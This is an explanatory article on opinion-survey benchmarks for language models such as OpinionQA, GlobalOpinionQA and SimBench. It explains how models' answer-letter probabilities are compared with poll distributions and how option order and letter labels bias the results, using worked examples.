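# Opinion-survey benchmarks for language models: what OpinionQA measures and how prompts change the answers

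## Why researchers give opinion polls to language models

An opinion-survey benchmark is a set of multiple-choice poll questions that researchers give to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers convert the model's answers into percentages and compare them with poll results from real groups of people. OpinionQA is an early and influential example. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

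Researchers give opinion polls to language models because people ask chatbots questions on which the public disagrees, and the chatbots often answer. Santurkar and colleagues mention Sparrow, a DeepMind system that expressed opposition to the death penalty, and Anthropic models that denied that AI is an existential threat to humanity. Such answers may shape what users believe, and they are hard to predict because many people influence them: the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who rated the model's responses, and the model's designers.

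Researchers still use the method and still argue about it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models the World Values Survey in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. Both the way the model was prompted and the way its answer was selected changed the results significantly. Depending on its setup, a study could overstate or understate how similar a model is to people.

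### From next-token probabilities to poll answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words the rest. To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text.

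A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. If the text so far asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", the most likely next token should be "Charles", then "Darwin". A prompt can also list lettered options and stop where a letter belongs, so that most of the probability should fall on the letters. A poll question fits this format. Suppose it has four options and the model gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. Researchers call these the letter probabilities, and OpinionQA treats them much as a pollster treats the shares of respondents who chose each option.

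Treating a model's answer probabilities like the shares of people who chose each answer in a poll is an analogy that deserves some caution. A poll result of 30% for B is a share of the people surveyed, while a model's probability of 0.30 for B is how often it would produce that letter if someone sampled the next token many times.

The numbers also depend on how far the developer has trained the model. Developers first train it only to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model continues text whether or not the continuation is an answer. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe two failures from OpenAI's early work. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. "Translate to French: The small dog" produced an English sentence in which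 the small dog crossed the road.

Developers turn a base model into a usable assistant by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Often they add a stage that uses human judgments about which of two responses is better. Models trained in these ways are called instruction-tuned, in the broad sense of the term, and they include the chatbots that the public uses. A base model's letter probabilities come from patterns in the text it learned from. The further training shifts those probabilities, possibly a long way, so a survey result for one kind of model is weak evidence about the other. OpinionQA's first test included both kinds.

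### Scoring without an answer key

Most tests of language models are quizzes in which every question has a correct option and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. One question in OpinionQA is about enthusiasm for driverless vehicles, with options from "Very enthusiastic" to "Not at all enthusiastic", and none of them is the correct answer. Santurkar and colleagues say that any response, even a refusal, encodes an opinion.

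Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's. Because people disagree, the comparison has to use an opinion distribution, which is the share of a group that chose each option. If a group splits 55 to 45 on a policy, a model that gives the majority answer every time matches the most common view. Repeating the correct answer would earn full marks on a quiz, but here repeating the majority answer leaves out the views of nearly half the group.

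Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model of the time, put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option for most questions. Human respondents almost never agree to that extent, even within one party. If the researchers had looked only at each group's most common answer, they would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats. The full distributions showed that it had reduced Democrats' varied views to one, with approval of Joe Biden at about 99%.

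Many of the questions also have ordinal options, which are answers with a natural order, such as "A great deal" down to "Not at all". OpinionQA's scoring formula counts missing by three steps as a larger error than missing by one.

### What researchers get from a poll

An established poll gives researchers better material than questions they write themselves, or than the political quizzes and model-generated contentious statements that some have used. Pew's staff choose topics that matter to the public and to policymakers, redraft the wording several times, and try out new questions in focus groups, interviews and pretests. They often ask an open question first to learn which answers people give unprompted, then build the list of options from those answers.

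Opinion polls also come with human answers. The 15 Pew surveys behind OpinionQA each had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Pew records their age, education, religion, income and party, among other things, and supplies weights that correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. Researchers can therefore work out the distribution of answers among widowed people or Catholics without interviewing anybody.

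Fixed options make the comparison possible, but they influence the answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 presidential election that asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but when people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it. The share who gave an answer that was not among the five was 8% with the list and 43% without it. The human distribution therefore depends partly on the options offered, and a model that receives the same options is under the same constraint.

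### How order and wording change human answers

People who read a questionnaire themselves are more likely to choose options near the top of the list, which survey researchers call a primacy effect. People who hear the options over the telephone are more likely to choose later ones. These effects are usually small. Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 percentage points across 21 surveys of its online panel, the same panel whose surveys supplied OpinionQA's questions. That figure comes from questions where respondents tick every option that applies, so it is only a rough guide to questions that allow one answer.

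For many questions, Pew deals with the problem by showing each respondent the options in a random order. Individuals still tend to pick options near the top of the list, but across the whole sample this no longer favors any particular option.

Ordinal options, such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor", are the exception. Pew generally keeps them in sequence because the sequence helps respondents see where each answer falls on the scale. It can still reverse the whole scale for some respondents. On one abortion question, half the sample sees "legal in all cases" first and the other half sees "illegal in all cases" first.

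Where Pew reversed the scale, the published human figure averages answers given under both orders, but OpinionQA's standard prompt shows the model only one, so the comparison is slightly mismatched.

Wording can change answers more than order does. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% wanted the law to let doctors provide terminally ill people with "the means to end their lives". Support was 44% when pollsters asked about doctors assisting such patients "in committing suicide". People also tend to agree with a statement simply because a pollster presents it. Researchers call this acquiescence bias and find more of it among less educated and less informed respondents. Pew prefers to have people choose between two opposing statements.

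In the classic experiment on question wording, from 1941, Donald Rugg divided a sample at random and gave each half a different version of the question, a design called a split ballot. He asked one half whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should *forbid* them. Answering "no" to the first question is logically equivalent to answering "yes" to the second. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches while only 54% would forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give the same experiment's figures as 62% and 46%. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the higher pair leaves out people with no opinion. In both sets of figures, changing the verb made a difference of at least 16 points.

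Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States, and found a larger effect than Rugg had. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap to indifferent respondents, who endorse neither a ban nor a permission and so say "no" to either version of the question. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reviews another explanation, that agreeing to a ban feels like an extreme position, so people want extra reasons before they take it.

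The gap does not always appear. In a 1989 US survey that Frankovic cites, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. She considers double-digit differences the exception.

Earlier questions in a survey also affect people's answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans in a Pew poll said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance, the figure was 88%. Pew's respondents answer a whole questionnaire, whereas a model in OpinionQA gets each question by itself, after the researchers have edited out references to earlier ones. The model's prompt therefore lacks some of the context that shaped the human answers.

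A model whose answers shift with the phrasing may therefore still be behaving like a person. To tell, one would have to know whether its answers shift on the same questions and in the same direction as people's do. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to test this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*

### What a survey score might mean

A survey score can be interpreted in more than one way. The most modest interpretation is that it describes the model's default answers, meaning the probability the model assigns to each option when given a particular question in a particular format with no further context. This interpretation needs no human data.

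Researchers also compare a model's default answers with those of the public, or of particular groups, to see whose they most resemble. Santurkar and colleagues call the average closeness *representativeness*. A model cannot score perfectly for every group, because the groups disagree. For example, no single distribution of answers on gun policy will match both Democrats and Republicans. Resemblance also doesn't show where the answers came from, since a model's answers can be close to a group's for reasons unrelated to that group's influence on the model.

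Researchers also use polls to test how well a model can imitate a group. They add a persona prompt, such as an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat, and check how close the new answers come to those of actual Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues call this *steerability*. A model could in principle do well for bitterly opposed groups, since it gets a different prompt for each.

A model's representativeness score, which is based on its default answers, doesn't show how well the model can imitate a particular group on request. A model whose default answers resemble those of liberals might reproduce conservatives' answers very well or very badly when asked to. The default answers are useful for learning what ordinary users will encounter, but anyone who hopes to replace survey respondents with a model needs evidence that it can imitate them.

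None of the readings requires the model to have views of its own. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" as shorthand, and state in a footnote that they "do not view LMs as having their own opinions". They think the models reflect the opinions of the humans involved in designing them, but measuring how similar a model's answers are to people's answers cannot establish where the model's answers came from.

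"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", the paper that introduced OpinionQA, describes it as a probe for noticing when a model misrepresents some group, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Developers usually try to raise benchmark scores, but whether a higher score on OpinionQA is an improvement depends on what the model is for. A model that matched the US public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices too, and one that could imitate any group on demand might deepen polarization by giving users their own side's views.

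## How the benchmarks are built and scored

Scoring a model on OpinionQA requires two opinion distributions for every question, one from people and one from the model, and a measure of the distance between them. Santurkar and colleagues had to make decisions at each step, such as how to treat people who refuse to answer and answer options that don't fit on a scale. Later benchmarks keep the overall plan but make several of these decisions differently, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on another.

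### The questions and the human answers

The questions come from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people in the US who take surveys repeatedly. Each poll had a main topic, such as guns (April 2017), trust in science (January 2019) or political views (July 2021), and supplied 67 to 139 questions.

Santurkar and colleagues edited questions so that each makes sense alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Pew also often asks one question about a list of items, such as how much each affects your happiness, followed by "money", "exercise" and so on. The researchers turned every item into a full question, such as how much exercise affects your happiness in life. One list can therefore account for several of the 1,498 questions. Because the model gets each question separately, it can't compare the items with each other as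 a panelist who rates them in a row can.

Some questions ask about respondents' own lives rather than their opinions, such as how many of the guns in their home are kept loaded, how much they trust their spouse or partner to handle money, or whether an employer has passed them over for promotion because they have children. A model has no such experiences, so a close match on these questions means only that the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters resemble how common each situation is among Americans.

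The questions are also spread unevenly across topics. 198 questions cover news, social media, data and privacy, while 73 cover guns, 19 cover immigration and 4 cover abortion. Because the overall score is an average over questions, the first group counts about fifty times as much as abortion.

For the human side of the comparison, the researchers scale the survey weights to sum to 1, then add up the weights of the people who chose each option. They repeat the calculation for each of the 60 groups. Each group is defined by one of 12 attributes, which include region, age, race, religion, income and political ideology. A widowed Catholic aged 70 therefore counts in the figures for widowed people, Catholics and people aged 65 and over, but OpinionQA has no group for people who fit all three descriptions.

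### From the prompt to the model's percentages

The standard prompt contains "Question:" and the question text, then the options on separate lines, lettered A, B, C and so on, and then "Answer:". The options appear in the order Pew supplies, with "Refused" last. Any persona prompt goes before the question.

Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence. Option A is "A great deal" and B is "A fair amount", while C stands for "Not too much" and D for "Not at all". The last option, E, is "Refused". The model is text-davinci-003, and the prompt can include a persona, such as a Democrat. The developer's programming interface (API) returns the logarithm of each option's probability, which is −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D.

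Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logarithm converts it back to an ordinary probability. A comes to 0.549 and B to 0.449, while C and D are each below two in a million. The four probabilities add up to 0.998. Dividing each by that total, a step called normalization, makes them sum to 1 and gives the model an opinion distribution of about 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%.

Normalization barely changes the numbers here because the model already put nearly all of its probability on the letters. With other models it can change them a lot. Suppose a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, and puts the other 0.70 on words that are not answers. Normalization turns the four probabilities into 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the final score does not show that the model was mostly not answering the question. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that every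 model put at least 30% of its probability on the letters on average, and that the instruction-tuned models put notably more there than the base models did. They consider this enough to show that the distributions are more than noise, although 30% is a fairly low threshold.

The companies' APIs returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, 100 from OpenAI and 10 from AI21, so an unlikely answer letter could be missing from the list. The researchers gave a missing letter the highest probability it could have had. This was either the probability of the least likely token on the list or the total probability left over by the list, whichever was smaller. For example, if the listed tokens add up to 0.97, leaving 0.03, and the least likely has 0.002, the missing letter gets 0.002. This method overstates the letter's true probability, usually by a trivial amount when the list has 100 entries.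 With 10 entries the error could be larger, especially for a base model that spreads its probability over many words.

The prompt lists "Refused" as an option, but Santurkar and colleagues remove it before normalizing because it has no natural place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". They report refusals separately, as the probability of the "Refused" letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. Pew's respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. The figure was 2% for text-davinci-003 but between 13% and 21% for the four base models, so the main score leaves out a good part of those models' output.

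Refusals are also excluded from the human figures. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which uses OpinionQA, reproduces an item about how safe people feel their community is from crime. The item still lists "Refused" as option E, but the human share for E is 0.0 and the other four shares add up to 100. Anyone who reuses the data has to drop the model's probability for E as well, or the model loses points for an answer that real respondents sometimes gave.

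### From two distributions to one score

The distance between the two distributions should account for the order of the options. If everybody in a poll answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "Not at all". Yet many standard measures, including total variation distance, which compares only the probability of each option, give both models the maximum distance from the public.

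Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance. They number the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and ask how much probability has to move, and over how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everything from "A great deal" to "A fair amount" costs 1, and moving it all to "Not at all" costs 3. With N options (not counting "Refused") the largest possible cost is N − 1. The score, which they call alignment, is:

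**alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1))**

A perfect match gives 1, and the greatest possible mismatch gives 0. In the example, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. A model's representativeness is the score the formula gives when it compares the model's default answers with those of the whole US sample or of one group.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simple way to calculate the distance between two distributions over ordered options. The method keeps a running total of each distribution from the first option onwards, takes the gap between the two totals at each option, and sums the gaps. The table does this for the gun question, using the model's figures from above and human figures invented for the example.

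| Option | Model | People (invented) | Model, running total | People, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 55% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 0.15 |
| A fair amount | 45% | 25% | 100% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Not too much | 0% | 20% | 100% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Not at all | 0% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.65. There are four options, so the score is 1 − 0.65/3, or about 0.78. These figures come from a prompt that listed "A great deal" first, and the same model might give different ones if the order were reversed.

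A score needs something to compare it with, because most distributions on a four-point scale are not very far apart and only extreme disagreement pushes the score near 0. A model can score 0.78 while giving no probability to two answers chosen by 35% of people. Putting 25% on every option, without reading the question, would give a distance of only 0.40 from the same people and a score of 0.87. Santurkar and colleagues mostly compare models with human groups, for example by working out how closely Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

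Some questions end with an option that does not continue the scale. If the options are "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither good nor bad", numbering them 1, 2, 3 would make "Neither" the most negative answer. Santurkar and colleagues give such a hedging option the average value of the others, so the three become 1, 2 and 1.5. This is sensible, but the formula's divisor, N − 1, is then too large if applied literally. With three options it is 2, although the ends of the scale are only 1 apart, so no model could score below 0.5. The paper describes the divisor as the largest possible distance, which here is 1.

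Placing "Neither" in the middle also assumes that people who choose it hold a view halfway between the other two answers. That may well be true of someone who thinks a trend is neither good nor bad. It is less obvious for someone who picks "No difference" when asked whether men or women make better leaders, because that person is rejecting the comparison.

### GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applies the idea to many countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international academic project that interviews at least 1,200 adults in each country.

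They tested a single Anthropic model, which the company had trained to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Their prompt presents the question and the lettered options as a message from a user. It then begins the assistant's reply by saying that if it had to select an option, "my answer would be (", so that the next token should be a letter. OpinionQA's template doesn't include the condition about having to select an option, so the two benchmarks use slightly different requests.

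Durmus and colleagues represent a country's opinion on a question by the share of its respondents who chose each option. Their formula gives every respondent equal weight, whereas OpinionQA uses survey weights. A country's score includes only questions that people there answered, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions. The national distribution shows how answers varied but not who gave them. The researchers acknowledge that treating a country as one unit is a simplification, because opinion varies so much within a country.

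The biggest difference is the measure of similarity, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate this distance, one averages the two distributions option by option, measures how far each is from that average using Kullback-Leibler divergence, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option. The order of the options does not affect the distance.

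The measure can handle "DK/Refused" (don't know or refused), which several of the published questions list as an ordinary lettered option, without anyone having to decide where it belongs on a scale. It also works for questions whose answers don't form a scale, such as which country the respondent would trust most to stop a massacre abroad.

However, the Jensen-Shannon distance can hide mistakes in the data because it gives the same value whatever order the options are in. One question asks how important a wealthy family is for getting ahead, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the prompt that Durmus and colleagues print, option A is "Not important at all", B is 1, C is "Very important", D is 2, and the rest follow up to 9. Because the top of the scale is in third place, a Wasserstein distance based on the letters would be meaningless. The Jensen-Shannon scoring is unaffected, but the model still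 had to answer from a jumbled list.

### What the two measures reward

On the gun question, with the same invented human shares, the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.45, which gives a similarity of about 0.55. OpinionQA's formula gave 0.78 for the same answers. A model that scores 0.78 on OpinionQA and 0.55 on the other benchmark may therefore represent world opinion as well as it represents U.S. opinion.

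The two can also rank models differently. Suppose half the public answers "A great deal" and half answers "Not at all". One model always answers "A great deal", and another always answers "A fair amount", which nobody chose.

| Model's answer | OpinionQA's score | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always "A great deal" | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Always "A fair amount" | 0.50 | 0 |

The models score equally well on the Wasserstein distance, because each is on average one and a half steps away from the public. On the Jensen-Shannon distance, a model gets credit only for probability it puts on options that people chose. When opinion is spread along a scale, the Wasserstein distance is the better choice, for the reason Santurkar and colleagues give. When the public is polarized, though, it gives a model substantial credit for a moderate answer that represents nobody. A researcher who wants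 to know whether a model flattens political disagreement would do well to report both distances.

### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 changed

Much of the newer work focuses more on how well a model can predict a named group's answers than on the model's default answers, because good predictions could help researchers pilot a survey before paying for a real one.

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP to train and test models on predicting how groups answer survey questions. Of its 3,362 questions, 3,229 come from Pew polls that OpinionQA did not use. The researchers used these for training. They gave the models a question and a description of a group, then adjusted the models until the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters approached that group's actual answers. With 22 groups, this makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. The other 133 questions are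 for testing and come from the General Social Survey, which is run by NORC at the University of Chicago rather than Pew.

Suh and colleagues excluded questions that had more than ten options or depended on earlier questions. Preparing the rest by hand would have been slow, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword them as lightly as possible. For example, an item that began "A cross" and then asked whether the respondent had any of the following for spiritual purposes became "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" The answer options stayed the same. The people in the poll had answered the original wording, so they and the model were given slightly different questions, though in a case like this the difference is hardly worrying.

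SubPOP keeps the Wasserstein distance for testing but adds two reference points for interpreting the scores. One is the distance from the human answers to an even spread over all the options, which averages 0.178 on OpinionQA. The other is the distance between the human sample and a fresh sample drawn from the same respondents, which is 0.031. A model can't be expected to do much better than 0.031, because sampling alone produces that much variation. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, scored 0.138 with an ordinary persona prompt and 0.094 after training on SubPOP, which is more than halfway from the first reference point to the second.

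In these results, "OpinionQA" refers to a subset of the original dataset. For their tests of persona prompts, Santurkar and colleagues chose 500 questions on which groups often disagree. Suh and colleagues call this subset OpinionQA and describe it as roughly 500 questions from 14 polls. Scores from the subset and from all 1,498 questions are not interchangeable, because the subset leaves out most of the questions on which everyone more or less agrees.

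*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, with participants from more than 130 countries. Besides opinion polls, it includes moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. One part has 7,167 test cases about each dataset's whole population, with at most 500 questions per dataset. The other has 6,343 cases about specific groups, and the researchers chose questions on which those groups differ. Every prompt tells the model that it is a group of people with certain characteristics, so SimBench doesn't measure the answers a model gives by default.

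Hu and colleagues obtain a base model's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, but they ask instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option.

SimBench's score measures how much better a model does than an even spread. It is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. On the gun question the differences are 15, 20, 20 and 15 points, so the distance is 0.35. The score is 100 × (1 − the model's distance ÷ the distance of an even spread). A perfect prediction scores 100, an even spread scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

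The formula can give extreme scores when people's answers are spread almost evenly. In the invented gun example, an even spread is only 0.15 away from people's answers, so the model would score −133. If people's answers were perfectly even, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between an even spread and people's answers across the whole dataset, rather than the distance for a single question.

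The effect on the headline numbers is large. The best of the 45 models SimBench tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and has since replaced several times. Its average total variation distance was 0.191, against 0.348 for an even spread. Subtracting those distances from 1, in the style of OpinionQA, would give 0.81 and 0.65, whereas SimBench's scores were 40.8 and 0. SimBench's scale makes it easier to see how much of the 0.81 a model could get just by spreading its answers evenly. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, which is worse than an even spread.

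SimBench scores models using total variation distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues defend this measure as easy to interpret and point out that, unlike Kullback-Leibler divergence, it does not become infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose. That is a fair argument against Kullback-Leibler divergence, but total variation distance still does not account for "A fair amount" being closer to "A great deal" than "Not at all" is. A single score for gambles, jokes and opinion scales probably has to ignore order, since many of those tasks have none, but this discards useful information about the OpinionQA questions in SimBench.

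Other recent studies stay closer to OpinionQA. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with models that have had further training, and takes all its human answers from the American Trends Panel. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) builds a weighted distribution for each group and question, much as OpinionQA does, but takes the model's distribution from the answers the model generates. It also examines how answers to different questions combine. OpinionQA's score doesn't measure this, so a model can match the percentages on abortion and on gun control and still combine those answers in ways that real people rarely do.

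Another problem is that a current model may have read the survey results during training, since Pew published OpinionQA's surveys between 2017 and 2021. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected their findings much. Survey data is usually stored in specialized files that are hard to read as ordinary text, and even the best models scored only about 60 out of 100 on the OpinionQA questions, far below what a model that had memorized the answers should get. These scores rule out wholesale memorization, but a model may still have read some of Pew's reports and news stories about them, which give many of the percentages in plain English.

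*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) avoids the problem by using new polls. Its 250 questions come from nine pollsters, including Gallup, YouGov and AP-NORC, whose fieldwork began between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Each model tested either has a reported training cutoff before then or was released before October. Most of the models estimate what percentage of a group chose each option in a real survey. Three small open models were poor at producing percentages directly, so for them the study uses a method very similar to OpinionQA's, with lettered options and letter probabilities. However, it addresses the model as a member of the group and averages the probabilities over the usual and reversed orders of the options.

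## How option order and letters change answers

A model may give the letter A a high probability because of the option printed beside it, because that option comes first, or because the model tends to produce an A after any question in this format. OpinionQA's standard prompt can't separate these explanations because, on the gun question, "A great deal" always comes first and has the letter A. To separate the explanations, researchers change the order or the letters and ask the model again.

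In the gun example, the model gave 55% to A and 45% to B, which scored 0.78 against the invented human shares of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model always gave the letters A and B those percentages, whichever options they labeled. The table shows how it would score with the options in different orders.

| Order of the options | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
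|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Reversed | 0% | 0% | 45% | 55% | 0.52 |
| Average of usual and reversed | 27.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 0.87 |
| One scrambled order | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Equal shares, for comparison | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 |

The model ignores the content of the options, so its behavior is the same when they are reversed, but its score falls by a third. Averaging its answers over the two orders gives 0.87, which is higher than either order alone and the same as giving every option an equal share. The average scores well because averaging any distribution with its mirror image centers it on the middle of the scale, and the invented public is close to the middle. The scrambled order that Santurkar and colleagues print as an example of shuffling also gives 0.87, but by luck.

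An order-averaged answer can therefore look representative while containing no information about guns. A simple safeguard is to compare the model's distributions for the two orders using OpinionQA's formula. Here they score 0.30, whereas a model that went by content alone would score 1 because it would give each option the same probability in both orders.

### Telling a letter preference from a position preference

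Reversing the options can show that something other than content is affecting the answers, but not whether it is the letter or the position. The first option is still labeled A, so a model that favors the letter and a model that favors the position give identical results. To tell these preferences apart, a researcher can leave the options where they are and reverse the letters, so that the list runs D, C, B, A from top to bottom.

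The table takes three imaginary models, all of which answer "A great deal" to the standard prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Always picks the letter A | Always picks the first option | Goes by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options, keep the letters in place | Not at all | Not at all | A great deal |
| Keep the options in place, reverse the letters | Not at all | A great deal | A great deal |

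Real models are mixtures of these, so researchers look at how far the probabilities move rather than at a single answer.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of this kind, which ran 20 models, all now several generations old, on three standard quizzes. Each quiz question has a right answer, so researchers can move that answer from letter to letter and measure how the model's accuracy changes. Llama-30B, a Meta model, got 53.1% right with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. Falcon-inst-40B had the opposite tendency, with 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C.

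Models don't all prefer the same letter. A-bias, a preference for A that also appears when models answer census questions, is only one possible pattern. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even within a family of models trained on the same data, which is evidence against the theory that models prefer certain letters simply because those letters are more common as answers in the training text. Within a single model, the preference was moderately similar across subjects.

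To find the cause of the bias, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters in some prompts and removed them in others. For each letter, they calculated the model's accuracy on questions where that letter was the correct answer, then measured bias as the standard deviation of those accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, this was 5.5 points with the usual prompt. Shuffling the letters, so that no letter always marked the same position, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option cut it to 1.0. They conclude that letter preference is a main cause of the bias and that position preference is weaker and less regular.

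I would trust the shuffling result more than the removal result, because

 removing the letters also changes how the researchers read the answer. For the open models, they had to compare the probabilities of whole options, adjusted for length, instead of single letters. Position preference also didn't vanish everywhere. It stayed pronounced in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B after the letters had gone, and in two Llama 2 models the unevenness on some quizzes rose slightly.

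Simple changes to the prompt helped little. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them fairly raised the figure on MMLU from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering lowered the figure to 4.5. With lowercase letters as option labels it was 6.8, and with numbers it was 3.8.

### When order matters most

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much option order could change the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 (the model in the gun example). For every question, they found the order that most helped the model and the order that most hurt it. On a set of logic puzzles, text-davinci-003 got 64.0% right in the original order, 24.6% in the least favorable orders and 98.7% in the most favorable. GPT-4 ranged from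 84.2% to 97.3% on the same puzzles and from 27% to 80% on abstract algebra.

Only someone who knows the right answers could order the options to reach the ends of these ranges. An ordinary shuffle changes a quiz score much less, because it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

In a quiz, the right answers are scattered over the letters, so errors from favoring one letter tend to cancel out. Opinion scales offer less of that protection, because those in OpinionQA mostly run from most to least. A model that favors A will therefore pick answers that express a lot of worry and trust and rate most things as very important, so its errors add up in one direction.

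Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that when a model is uncertain among its top two or three options, their position determines which one it picks. Their evidence is indirect but consistent. Models were more sensitive to order on the quizzes where they made more mistakes. When the researchers asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order had changed their answer.

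They also found that order had the most influence when the two leading options stood first and last, and the least when they stood next to each other. Zheng and colleagues object that this study never separated letters from positions, so what it calls positional bias may be partly a preference for certain letters. The objection is fair, but the point about indecision still holds and matters for polls. A model can have good reason to be certain about a chemistry question, but a question that divides the public has several reasonable answers, so the letters can influence the model's choice more.

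### Estimating a letter preference and removing it

The direct remedy is to ask each question in several orders and average the probabilities for each option. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, but four rotations require fewer queries. Each rotation moves the top option of the previous order to the bottom, so every option appears with every letter exactly once.

Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method still, called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things:

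**probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the option beside it**

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the results still have to be scaled to sum to 1. PriDe estimates the letter preference from a small sample of questions, then divides it out of the answers to all the others.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question. With "Yes" as A and "No" as B, it assigns a probability of 0.80 to A and 0.20 to B. With the options swapped, it assigns 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, so the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

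1. For each letter, multiply its probabilities from the two orders and take the square root. This gives 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B. Both options have now spent one turn beside each letter, so their influence is the same for A and B and drops out.
2. Scale the results to sum to 1. The letter preference is 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B.
3. Divide the original probabilities by the letter preference. "Yes" becomes 0.80 ÷ 0.71, or 1.13, and "No" becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.29, or 0.69.
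4. Scale again. The corrected answer is 62% "Yes" and 38% "No".

Starting from the swapped order gives the same 62%. Simply averaging the two orders would give 60%.

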